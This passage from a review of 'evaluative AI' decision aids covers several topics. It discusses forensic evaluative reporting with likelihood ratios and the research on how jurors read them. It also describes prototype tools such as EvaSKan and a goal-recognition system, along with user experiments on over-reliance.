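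The interface should show overlapping findings as one item, or show that the program treated them as independent. It should also show whether the percentages describe real cases or the classifier's own labels, and how many cases they come from. If a finding occurred in 6 of 10 patients with a disease and 2 of 10 without it, the ratio of the two rates is 3. If the counts were 5 and 3 instead, the ratio would be 1.7. Good (2003) suggested representing an uncertain weight by a bell curve instead of a single number. The curves for independent findings are easy to add, so the total can come with a margin of error.

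For many decisions, nobody has the data to calculate likelihoods. Yin and colleagues avoid the need for them by using formal argumentation, in which a program links statements according to whether they support or attack each other. Their system arranges the arguments in three layers to work out the strength of each hypothesis. In their fever-and-cough example, the strengths of the three treatments add up to 1.11, so they can't be the probabilities that each treatment is the best one. A doctor can see which statements count for or against each treatment, but the strengths don't show how often a treatment with a strength of 0.40 would be the right choice.

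## What can forensic science teach about reporting evidence without a verdict?

Forensic scientists also report evidence to people who will make the decision. An examiner who finds glass on a suspect's coat may know how often people carry glass on their clothes, but doesn't hear the witnesses or check the alibi. Many examiners therefore practise evaluative reporting. They state how much more probable their findings are under one account of events than under another, and leave the probability of guilt to the court.

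### Two accounts, fixed in advance

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set out the method in a guideline, ENFSI (2015). According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the network was working to introduce it in nearly sixty laboratories, and the Dutch institute had used it since 2010.

An examiner starts with two propositions, usually one from the prosecution and one from the defence. If the defence offers none, the examiner can adopt a reasonable one and say so. Without an alternative, the examiner may describe the findings but not report how strong they are.

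The propositions have to address what the parties dispute. Suppose a man accused of a sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his fingers and says it got there through ordinary social contact. A DNA profile can be very strong evidence that the DNA is the victim's, but he doesn't deny that. The examiner should compare how probable the finding is after an assault and after social contact. ENFSI tells examiners who lack the data for this comparison not to substitute the easier question of whose DNA it is, because the court might take the very large likelihood ratio for that question as support for the assault.

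The next step is pre-assessment, in which the examiner writes down the possible findings, and how probable each would be under each proposition, before examining anything. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that the findings were expected all along. The examiner also may not change the propositions to suit the results. For example, someone who kicks in a double-glazed window should have a lot of glass from both panes on their clothes. If the examiner finds only two fragments, both from one pane, the shortage is itself evidence, which the examiner would miss by asking only whether those fragments came from that pane.

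Once the results are in, the examiner works out the likelihood ratio and then chooses words to match it. ENFSI gives this example of a scale:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | Findings are … if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | much more probable |
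| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | far more probable |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | exceedingly more probable |

These labels are much more cautious than the grades Le and colleagues used for house prices. A ratio of 150 is "decisive" evidence in their program but only "moderately strong" support on ENFSI's scale.

### Glass on a coat

One of ENFSI's worked examples concerns a burglary. An alarm went off at a house, and police found a man standing by a gate in the perimeter fence. Someone had smashed a window to get in. The man denied breaking it or being close to the scene, and said he was looking for a dog. Police took his overcoat within the hour.

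The examiner found more than twenty fragments of glass on the coat and tested eight. Six matched the window, and the other two matched each other but not the window. The propositions were that the man broke the window and climbed in, or that he had nothing to do with the incident. The calculation compares the probability of these findings under each one:

| | He broke the window | He had nothing to do with it |
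|---|---|---|
| Groups of unrelated glass on the coat | One: 0.26 | Two: 0.12 |
| A large group is present | Transferred from the window: 0.8 | Already on the coat: 0.05 |
| That group matches the window | Certain: 1 | By coincidence: 0.009 |
| Ways to have one matching group | 1 | 2 (either group could be the match) |
| Product | 0.208 | 0.000108 |

The size and type of the group that didn't match affect both columns equally, so they cancel. The 0.26, 0.12 and 0.05 come from surveys of glass on people's clothing. The 0.009 comes from a laboratory database in which 19 of 2,326 samples matched. The 0.8 is the examiner's judgment, made before the results, of how often breaking such a window would leave a large group on such a coat.

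Dividing 0.208 by 0.000108 gives about 1,900, which the examiner rounds to 2,000. The model report concludes that the findings provide strong support for the proposition that the man broke the window, rather than the proposition that he had nothing to do with it. It adds that they are "in the order of 2000 times more probable" if he broke it. Elsewhere it mistakenly calls them "far more probable", a phrase that ENFSI's scale reserves for ratios above 10,000.

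The alternative, "he had nothing to do with it", leaves out the possibility that he stood nearby while someone else broke the window, which could also have put glass on his coat. ENFSI warns that this kind of alternative may produce the largest possible ratio. The examiner used this one because it matched the man's own account. But if a court thinks he lied about where he was standing and suspects an accomplice, it can't use the figure of 2,000 to decide which of them broke the window.

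### The prosecutor's fallacy

The statement "the findings are 2,000 times more probable if he broke the window" gives a likelihood ratio. Reading it as "it is 2,000 times more probable that he broke the window" is an easy mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy or transposing the conditional. The odds that he broke the window also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence leaves the odds at 1 to 1,000, the glass raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the probability at 99.95%.

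Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, explain the same error with DNA. Suppose a suspect's profile matches a stain from a crime, and one person in a million would match by chance. More than 300 people in the United States would then match, so if nothing else connects the suspect to the crime, the probability that the suspect left the stain is roughly 1 in 300. The error is to conclude that there is only one chance in a million that someone else left it.

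The opposite mistake is the defence attorney's fallacy, which treats the match as worthless because 300 other people share it. But the match has ruled out nearly everyone in the country, so ordinary evidence, such as living in the same street, may be enough to single out one person.

### The new international standard

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published Part 4 of ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), a standard for interpreting forensic findings. It applies to every forensic discipline, whether examiners base their opinions directly on human judgment or on a statistical model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says it covers both evaluative work and investigative work, in which an examiner suggests explanations before there are two accounts to compare.

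The standard allows likelihood ratios to be expressed in words as well as numbers. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists Part 4 among the documents that advocate verbal expressions, especially when an examiner assigns the ratio by judgment. Part 5, on reporting, recommends showing readers the whole verbal scale so they can see where a phrase such as "moderate support" falls.

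Forensic bodies that agree on principles can still use the same words for different strengths of evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales calls its guidance broadly compatible with the ISO standard. But *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* points out that the guidance uses "much more probable" for ratios of 100 to 1,000. In ENFSI's scale, the same phrase means 1,000 to 10,000.

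### An appeal court objects

The best-known legal criticism of the method is R v T, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. At the murder trial, a footwear examiner compared marks at the scene with Nike trainers from the defendant's house. The examiner told the jury there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks, according to the legal scholar David Kaye's *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012).

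That phrase came from a likelihood ratio based on the shoes' pattern, size, wear and damage. The marks showed damage that the trainers didn't have, according to the Open University's account of the case. This should have counted against a match, but the examiner gave it a ratio of exactly 1, which made it neutral. The court overturned the conviction.

The judges also objected to the calculation itself. LCCSA's *R v T (2010)* (2010), a note for London solicitors, reports the main ruling that the statistics on footwear were not reliable enough to support an opinion based on a formula. An examiner who went beyond saying that the shoe "could have" or "could not have" made the mark had to explain that the view was subjective and avoid the word "scientific", which might suggest a precision that wasn't there.

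Berger and colleagues replied in *Evidence evaluation* (2011) that parts of the judgment could harm the future of forensic science, and many scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement defending the method. The court was right that rough figures can look more exact than they are. But an examiner who avoids the formula still has to estimate how common such shoes are before saying that a mark is a good match, and leaving out the figures makes that estimate harder to challenge.

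The Court of Appeal softened the rule five months later in R v South, a burglary appeal. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (Kaye, 2012) explains that a jury could hear the verbal equivalent of a ratio, without the numbers behind it, as long as the expert didn't call it scientific. The expert could even give a personal opinion on whether the shoe made the mark.

### Whose ratio is it?

Iyer and Lund (2017), two statisticians at NIST, raise a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argue that Bayesian decision theory covers how people revise their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratios, and doesn't call for jurors to multiply their odds by an examiner's ratio, which includes the examiner's personal judgments.

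They suggest calculating the ratio under a range of plausible assumptions and showing how much the results vary. If another expert put the chance of transfer in the glass case at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the ratio would fall to about 960. If that expert also thought such glass was twice as common, it would fall to about 480, which is only moderately strong support.

*A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson et al., 2018) argues that Iyer and Lund misunderstood the method, since everyone agrees that the decision maker should not accept an expert's likelihood ratio without further thought. The remaining question is whether the report gives jurors enough information to assess the ratio, and a single number doesn't. One remedy is to report a range. In an example from LRCFS's *Communicating uncertainty*, fibres found in a house are said to provide 10 to 100 times more support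 for one account than for another, instead of 50 times.

Ranges matter most when the inputs come from experience. ENFSI lets examiners who lack data use their own probabilities if they can justify them. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were off by an average of 20 percentage points. An examiner can guess at the probability of a common event but needs data for a rare one, where an error that large changes the result much more. In the glass case, lowering the 0.8 by 20 points would cut the ratio from about 1,900 to 1,400, while raising the 0.009 by 20 points would cut it to about 80.

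### Measured error rates

In 2016 PCAST, President Obama's council of science advisers, called for better evidence that methods such as fingerprint and firearms comparison work. It wanted studies that measure how often examiners are wrong in tests where the researchers know the correct answer.

The arithmetic supports the demand. If one person in a million would match a DNA profile by chance, the likelihood ratio for a match is a million. But if laboratories wrongly report a match once in every thousand comparisons of DNA from different people, the ratio for a reported match is only about 1,000. A more discriminating DNA test would barely raise this ratio, because nearly all the false matches would be laboratory errors rather than coincidences. ENFSI concedes that the match probabilities examiners report do not include laboratory error.

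Morrison and colleagues accept PCAST's call for validation but criticise its proposal to set a similarity threshold and treat everything above it as a match, because two nearly identical measurements can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. They prefer statistical models that convert the measurements directly into a ratio.

Researchers have also used error rates to check whether examiners' wording matches the strength of their evidence. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* calculates likelihood ratios from tests of firearms examiners and concludes that their usual verbal scale may overstate the evidence. The study of facial identification found that measured ratios were modest compared with the published scales, and suggests this is because the scales were designed with DNA in mind, where ratios are very large.

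### What jurors make of it

Evaluative reporting depends on readers understanding the report. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) tested this with students and paid online participants. When an expert described a ratio of 4.5 as "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, the typical participant became less convinced of guilt. This is called the weak evidence effect: people read weak support for a claim as evidence against it. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* reports that participants also found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating.

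In a follow-up by Martire's group, 64% of people who saw only the words showed the weak evidence effect, compared with 13% of those who saw a number. Showing the whole verbal scale alongside the words cut the rate to 32%, which somewhat supports ISO's recommendation. ENFSI's other wording, "slightly more probable if", might avoid the effect, but none of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed had tested it.

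Numbers may cause a different problem by encouraging the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Newman gave 541 online participants a hypothetical trial with either DNA or shoeprint evidence, then asked whether statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Of those who had seen a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one statement of the fallacy, compared with 26% of those who had seen only words. However, the wrong statements closely resembled the numerical testimony, so some people may have agreed with them without reading carefully.

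Stronger DNA evidence affected verdicts however the expert expressed it, but stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave the probability that a random person's shoe would match. People may doubt, with good reason, that a shoeprint can be a million-to-one finding.

A more consistent result across studies is that people adjust their beliefs far too little. Morrison and colleagues calculated how much participants had changed their odds and found that a likelihood ratio of a million often had the effect of a ratio below ten. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because seven of the papers asked about guilt, while the ratio concerned only who had left the trace. A juror can accept that a shoe made a mark without being sure that its owner committed the crime.

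Explaining the likelihood ratio doesn't seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert giving a ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation. The analysis of individual errors excludes people who started at even odds, because for them the prosecutor's fallacy gives the correct answer. Among the rest, 7 of 232 who heard the explanation revised their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who didn't hear it. The rates of the prosecutor's fallacy were 13% and 17%, respectively, and the researchers did not consider this convincing evidence of a benefit.

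The format of an expert's conclusion may matter less in a full report. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, describes a study by Bali and Martire in which people read an entire expert report instead of an extract. Whether the conclusion was given in numbers, in words or as a categorical statement made no significant difference to how they assessed the report.

### What a decision aid can borrow

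A decision-support tool can work from a pair of propositions, comparing two diagnoses without choosing between them, just as a forensic examiner compares two accounts of a burglary. Its designers can also use pre-assessment, fixing the alternatives and the probabilities before the patient arrives so that nobody chooses them to suit the findings.

A program that reads "asymmetric shape" from a photograph can be wrong, just as an examiner can report a false match. The ratio the program displays should therefore reflect how often it misreads shapes, not only how often melanomas are asymmetric. The experiments on jurors suggest showing numbers next to any labels, since a doctor might read "weak evidence for melanoma" as reassurance.

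The safeguards around the forensic report are harder to copy. A trained examiner can notice that a case is unusual and explain which figures are guesses, and a colleague reviews the work. In court, the defence has a strong reason to attack the examiner's assumptions and propose a different alternative. A doctor using decision-support software has no opponent to do this, and the software usually chooses the alternative. Doctors also have minutes rather than days to consider the evidence.

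The biggest difference between the courtroom and the clinic is in who can set the starting probability. Forensic examiners leave it out because the court has heard the other evidence and has the legal authority to decide on guilt. In a clinic, the doctor and the decision aid each have part of the information needed to set it. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving courts a table showing how a likelihood ratio would change several starting odds. A decision aid could go further by proposing a starting probability, letting the doctor change it, and doing the multiplication that mock jurors rarely get right.

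## What evaluative systems have been built?

Few evaluative systems exist. In 2026, Yin and colleagues counted only a handful of attempts to put Miller's proposal into practice. Most are research prototypes, and Miller worked on several of them.

### EvaSKan

Miller's skin-lesion screen was only a drawing. *Visual Evaluative AI*, by Le and colleagues, presents a working tool for the same seven diagnoses, with a web application called EvaSKan. The user uploads a dermatoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the skin) or opens one of three examples, then selects a diagnosis. The application shows evidence for and against that diagnosis, but not which diagnosis the model prefers.

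EvaSKan's evidence consists of concepts, which are visual features that a person could recognise, such as a whitish veil over the lesion. Its underlying image-recognition networks normally reduce a picture to about 2,000 numbers that a doctor cannot interpret, and sort lesions by those numbers. EvaSKan condenses the numbers into a few concepts, then calculates a weight of evidence for each concept by comparing images of the selected diagnosis with images of the other diagnoses.

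One of the two versions finds the concepts unsupervised, by searching the training images for recurring patterns. These patterns have no names, so the demonstration lists them as "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". For each feature, the screen marks the relevant area on the patient's image and shows five training images with the same feature. The doctor has to work out what they have in common.

The other version uses a bank of 12 named concepts, such as "atypical pigment network". For each one, the researchers trained a detector on 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. These training images came from a different collection than the images used for diagnosis. The diagnostic images have no concept labels, so the researchers couldn't directly check the detectors on them.

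An online tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, explains the screen used in a later study. Blue bars show features that support the selected diagnosis, and red bars show features that count against it. The user divides 100 points among the seven diagnoses with sliders. The tutorial warns that the tool can find wrong evidence or give it the wrong weight, and tells users they don't need to look at every diagnosis.

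Le and colleagues tested the models on 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, with a maximum of 100. The table gives averages over 20 runs for three standard image networks.

| Network | Original network | Eight learned concepts | Twelve named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
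| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

Scores typically varied by five to eight points between runs, so most of these gaps mean little. With ResNeXt-50, seven learned concepts did about as well as all 2,048 of the network's features, while five concepts scored only 73.2.

Le and colleagues take these results as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but the combined evidence can favour the right diagnosis even when some pieces of it are wrong.

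The training set may also distort EvaSKan's weights, because it contained 1,000 images of each diagnosis. Ordinary moles are far more common than the other six diagnoses, so the weights seem to be based on comparing melanoma with a mixture of lesions that clinics don't see.

### Hair as evidence

The unsupervised version finds any pattern that helps describe the training images, whether or not it has medical meaning. *Domain 2*, a web page of materials from the EvaSKan user study, lists the seven concepts the study used. One is "Lines (Hair)", so irrelevant hair appears on the screen as evidence.

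This helps someone checking the model, since it shows that the model relies on hair, but a doctor diagnosing a lesion has to ignore the hair. That is fairly easy in EvaSKan, because hair is easy to recognise and the screen shows no total score that the doctor would have to correct. An artefact of the lighting or camera would be harder to spot.

The same list includes "irregular pigmentation" twice and "dark irregular pigmentation" once, so a lesion with uneven colour could get three bars for what a dermatologist would probably consider one finding.

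The named version doesn't list hair, because its bank contains only medical concepts. But it can't show a doctor anything outside that bank, and its scores were slightly lower.

### Working out where a car is going

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, built a system for inferring a person's or machine's goal from its actions. The hypotheses are the possible goals, and each action is evidence.

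In one example, a car could be driving to a supermarket, a gas station or a park. The algorithm plans the best route to each place. After every move, it plans the best route from the car's current position to each place and compares the whole trip with the original best route. A destination becomes less likely as the detour needed to reach it grows.

The first two moves lie on the best route to all three places. The car then turns right, away from the park, and later passes the turn-off for the gas station. The system gives these weights:

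| Goal | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 0 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.64 |
| Gas station | 0 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.76 |

To keep the display short, the system selects only the strongest evidence for and against each goal. The supporting evidence is the move with the highest weight, and the opposing evidence is the move at which the weight fell most. The screen would show move 6 as the evidence for the supermarket. For the gas station it would show move 4 in favour and move 6 against, and for the park, move 3 against.

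The rule for supporting evidence has a flaw. Its formula compares a goal's probability after all the moves so far with its probability at the start, so the figures in the table are running totals. Move 6 added only 0.13 to the case for the supermarket, while move 5 added 0.25. For the gas station, the right turn at move 3 supplied 0.22 of the 0.26 that the system credits to move 4. Choosing the move with the largest rise would fix this and match the rule for opposing evidence.

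The system also assumes that all goals are equally likely at the start, so it would ignore a driver's habit of going to the same supermarket every Friday.

### Guessing a vessel's destination

Alshehri and colleagues tested the system with 275 online participants, who looked at still images from a simulated vessel-tracking system. In each of six scenarios, participants estimated which of three ports a vessel was heading for and decided whether to send the Coast Guard to check for illegal fishing. The algorithm was right half the time.

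One group saw the algorithm's predicted goal with an explanation. A second saw the probability of every goal with an explanation. The third saw only the evidence for and against each goal. The table uses Brier scores to compare the accuracy of the evidence group with that of the other two.

| Evidence group compared with | Decision | Scenarios better | Scenarios worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
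| Predicted goal and explanation | Destination | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted goal and explanation | Coast Guard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probabilities and explanation | Destination | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Probabilities and explanation | Coast Guard | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The results are less impressive than the paper's summary, which says the system outperformed both alternatives in complex scenarios. On destination, the evidence group beat the predicted-goal group in three of the four complex scenarios, but did worse in the fourth and in both simple ones.

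The algorithm's error rate, rather than the complexity of the scenario, may explain this result. However hard the scenario is, people who see the algorithm's answer should do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. The reliance results for the destination task fit this explanation. The evidence group made fewer mistakes than either of the other groups when the algorithm was wrong, and more when it was right. An algorithm that is wrong half the time therefore favours any design that hides its answer. With a more accurate algorithm, the losses from hiding the answer could outweigh the gains.

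The reliance results for the Coast Guard task are hard to interpret because the paper describes a p-value of 0.02 as not significant and one of 0.11 as marginally significant. Under the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the first would be significant.

The group that saw probabilities took 15% longer than the evidence group. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that people in the evidence group didn't fully evaluate every option and used the evidence to confirm what they already thought. If so, their speed is a bad sign. Participants also found the explanations of a predicted goal more satisfying and detailed than the evidence. Nobody worked without an aid, so the study can't show whether the evidence was better than no aid.

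### Explaining a ranking

Castelnovo and colleagues applied evaluative AI to rankings in 2023. Their explanations compare two items in a ranked list and give the points for and against placing one above the other. For a list of job applicants, this would help a recruiter who wonders whether the second candidate should be first. However, the recruiter still sees the system's order and may anchor on it.

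### Tools that the user can correct

The skin-cancer prototype by Zheng and colleagues gives the user more control than EvaSKan does. Its model identifies seven features that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network, and bases its diagnosis on those features alone. A heat map shows which part of the image the model used to identify each feature.

Besides correcting a feature, a doctor can mark a suspicious area and have the system suggest possible diagnoses. The model chooses them by conformal prediction, which makes the list long enough to include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The list is longer when the model is less certain. The doctor can also drag any other diagnosis onto the list.

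Each diagnosis on the list comes with supporting and contradicting features. Blue dots mark features the doctor has confirmed, and grey dots mark those that only the software has identified. The doctor can remove a feature or move it to the other side, which could show what difference a misleading feature makes. The researchers had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

The strength of the evidence comes from the model's internal weights, not from likelihood ratios, so it describes the model rather than the diseases.

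### Two rival diagnoses

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), designed a format in which a doctor sees two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and must choose between them. In one version, a single system presents both diagnoses. In the other, two systems each argue for one diagnosis, like lawyers in court.

They planned to compare both versions with a single recommendation, using medical students, clinicians and ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Data collection was still under way when they described the study. The AI was simulated, so the study tests the format, not whether software can generate such arguments. Every participant saw the single recommendations first, so practice could explain any improvement with the rival diagnoses.

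Two diagnoses are easier to consider than seven, but showing only two is useless if both are wrong. If the arguments are written to persuade, doctors may also choose a diagnosis because its argument is better written.

### Newer designs

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and picked out the words that supported their answer. One version of a support tool let them explore the evidence and the system's uncertainty without seeing a recommendation. Another gave a recommendation but also let them explore other interpretations.

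*EVis+* (2026) is a tool for exploring geoscience data, so it is related to evaluative AI but not an example of it. Software agents turn an insight from the scientific literature into a hypothesis and suggest charts to test it. The researcher can edit the hypothesis, the charts and the question that goes with each chart. Shading on the charts separates the conditions in which the hypothesis predicts an effect from those in which it doesn't, so the researcher can compare the two.

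### Three design choices

These systems differ in who supplies the hypotheses, when the evidence appears and whether the user sees the system's overall answer.

| System | Who supplies the hypotheses | When evidence appears | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaSKan | Fixed list of seven; the user picks one | On request | Hidden |
| House-price tool | Fixed list of three; the user picks one | On request | Hidden |
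| Vessel tool | Fixed list of goals | All at once | Hidden |
| Prototype by Zheng and colleagues | The system makes a shortlist; the user can add to it | With each diagnosis on the list | Shortlist shown |
| Rival diagnoses | The system offers two | Both at once | Two competing answers |

Users who supply their own hypothesis keep control but may never consider the correct one. EvaSKan offers all seven diagnoses without suggesting where to start.

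Users may not read evidence that they have to request. The prototype in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* shows no evidence until the user asks for it, partly so that the researchers could study what people chose to open. Showing everything at once avoids this problem, but seven diagnoses with eight features each would fill the screen with 56 bars. The vessel tool keeps its display manageable by showing only the strongest evidence, which makes a bad selection rule matter more.

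Even when a tool hides its overall answer, users can often work it out by comparing the evidence for each option. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) includes the training material for the house-price tool, in which the user picks a low, medium or high price from a menu to see the evidence for it as a set of bars. In one example, every feature supports "medium", and the instructions explain that the user can therefore be confident in that answer. The version of the tool that makes recommendations also gives "medium" for the same house. Alshehri and colleagues accept that people can over-rely on such a tool, because the evidence can guide them towards the system's answer.

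### What is missing from Miller's loop

None of these decision aids can propose a hypothesis from outside a fixed list. Even the prototype by Zheng and colleagues, which comes closest to Miller's full design, lets doctors add only diagnoses that the model already covers. If a lesion is something else, the evidence for all the listed diagnoses will be misleading. *EVis+* does let the researcher rewrite the hypothesis, but it is meant for exploring data, not for choosing between treatments or diagnoses.

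Miller also wanted users to be able to ask what evidence favors one hypothesis over another. The explanations for rankings provide this evidence for pairs of items. EvaSKan and the vessel tool compare each hypothesis with all the others combined, so a doctor deciding between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma has to compare two separate sets of bars.

All the decision aids lack two of Miller's ideas for the later stages. None responds to the findings a user marks as support for a diagnosis, and none records the user's reasons and rejected alternatives. EvaSKan's sliders capture only how likely the user thinks each diagnosis is. *EVis+* comes closest to such a record, with note cards on which researchers save their comments and the relevant data alongside the hypothesis they were testing.

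Unlike QMR, the diagnostic tools also can't suggest what to check next. EvaSKan works only with the image it receives, even when a biopsy or a question about itching would settle the diagnosis.

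## Do people decide better with evidence than with a recommendation?

At least four controlled experiments, all with members of the public recruited online, have compared evaluative AI with a system that recommends an answer. People who saw evidence did better in the house-price experiment, where the system was right half the time, but no better in the income and word-puzzle experiments, where it was right 70% to 75% of the time. The vessel-tracking experiment described earlier gave mixed results.

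### House prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw each house's construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. They divided 100 points among the three prices, and earned a £2 bonus on top of their £4 fee if they got at least nine houses right.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

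- **Recommendation:** 102 people saw the price that a model predicted, with bars showing how each fact counted for or against that price.
- **Evidence:** 101 people saw no prediction, but could choose any of the three prices from a menu and see the bars for it.
- **Unlabelled evidence:** 99 people saw the bars for the model's prediction, but not which price they referred to. This is a type of cognitive forcing, meant to make people work out the answer.

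Le and colleagues chose twelve houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six, and was confident about half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Participants knew that the tool could be wrong but not how often.

| | Recommendation | Evidence | Unlabelled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 24.4% | 41.2% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.295 |
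| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

Compared with the recommendation, the evidence reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The model was wrong as often as it was right, so the drop in over-reliance outweighed the rise in under-reliance. If over-reliance counts every wrong answer about the six houses the model got wrong, the evidence group chose the right price 61% of the time, the recommendation group 54% and the unlabelled group 52%. Someone who always followed the model would have been right 50% of the time.

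There was no group without any aid, so the experiment can't show whether 61% is better than people would have managed alone.

The Brier scores also favour the evidence group, but they measure accuracy poorly here because Le and colleagues scored only the points a person put on their preferred price. Lower scores are better, and with three prices, a hesitant wrong answer can score better than a fairly confident right one. Putting 34 points on the wrong price scores 0.34² = 0.12, while putting 60 points on the right price scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Anyone who put 50 points on their favourite for every house would have scored 0.25, better than the average of any group, whether or not their answers were right. The gap between 0.27 and 0.29 may therefore partly reflect lower confidence in the evidence group.

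Participants also rated trust, difficulty and how much they felt in control of the decision. None of these ratings differed significantly between the evidence and recommendation groups. Giving people more control is one of Miller's main reasons for withholding the recommendation, so the result for control is disappointing for the proposal. However, each person used only one version of the tool and had nothing to compare it with.

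### How people used the evidence

In a second study, Le and colleagues gave the same task to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer. They kept this separate from the main experiment because explaining answers makes people think harder, which could have changed the results.

People in the evidence group referred to the model's evidence more often than the other groups did. Those with unlabelled evidence mostly ignored it and reasoned from the facts about the house. Those with a recommendation used the facts to check it. For example, one participant rejected the model's recommendation because it didn't seem to account for the age of a very old house.

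The evidence group could also see when two prices were almost equally likely. For one house, "low" and "medium" had a similar amount of evidence for and against them. One participant chose "medium" because the house's age counted strongly against "low". The recommendation group saw bars for only one price, so a close call looked like any other prediction.

### Deceptive evidence

Le and colleagues call evidence "deceptive" when it most strongly supports a wrong answer. In one question about a house's price, all six facts supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the house had sold for a high price.

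The training had taught them to do this, because the practice house whose facts all supported "medium" had sold for a medium price. This house had not.

A recommendation would not have helped, because the model would have recommended "medium" as well. The evidence may also have been calculated correctly. The six facts did not include the size of the house, for example, and a large house of average quality might sell for a lot. Turing's calculations showed that even correct evidence sometimes favours the false hypothesis, so a person can reasonably follow the evidence and still be wrong.

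A participant could have avoided the mistake only with information the tool lacked. A buyer who has visited the house or a doctor who has examined the patient may have such information, but these participants had only the six facts. The design also made deceptive evidence unusually common, because half of the model's confident predictions were wrong, and confident predictions are normally right more often than that.

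### What "reliance" means when there is no recommendation

The evidence group had no recommendation to follow, so Le and colleagues measured agreement, meaning whether a person's answer matched the model's hidden prediction.

People can agree with a system without relying on it. A house with poor construction in a bad location looks cheap to almost anyone, so if it sold for a high price, an unaided person would probably make the same mistake as the model. If, for example, 45% of unaided people chose the model's wrong answers, the evidence would account for only about 8 points of the 53% over-reliance.

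Measures of under-reliance have the same problem, because a person who disagrees with a correct hidden prediction may have studied the evidence and rejected it, or may never have looked at it.

The comparison between groups is still useful because they all judged the same houses, so something about the display must have caused the 21-point gap between the recommendation and evidence groups. But the 53% figure doesn't mean that following the system led people in the evidence group to the wrong answer 53% of the time.

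Having more than two options creates another complication. Alshehri and colleagues count every wrong decision as over-reliance if the algorithm was also wrong. If a vessel is heading for port 1, the algorithm favours port 2 and the participant chooses port 3, they count this as over-reliance, even though the participant rejected the algorithm's answer. Le and colleagues define over-reliance in words as making the same decision as the model, but their formula likewise counts any wrong answer. With only two options, the definitions are equivalent because there is only one wrong answer.

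Researchers could measure reliance on evidence more directly by changing the evidence. For example, they could show some people a bar supporting "high" and others the same bar reversed, then compare the two groups' answers. They could also include an unaided group, or ask people to answer before and after seeing the evidence, although requiring a first answer may itself change how people use the tool.

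None of these measures would show whether people relied on the evidence too much or too little. If the evidence makes "medium" 80% likely, a sensible person chooses "medium" and is wrong one time in five. Over-reliance on evidence should mean treating it as stronger than it is. To detect that, researchers would have to compare people's confidence in an answer with how often evidence of that strength points to the correct one.

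### Incomes

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University tested the proposal on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz asked only four questions and paid a bonus of up to £6 for accurate answers, to imitate the infrequent, higher-stakes decisions that Miller had in mind.

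The tool used a simple statistical model, which was correct for 15 of the 20 people in the experiment. The tool calculated the evidence with SHAP. Participants in an earlier trial had trouble understanding bar charts, so Kornowicz added a written description of the evidence.

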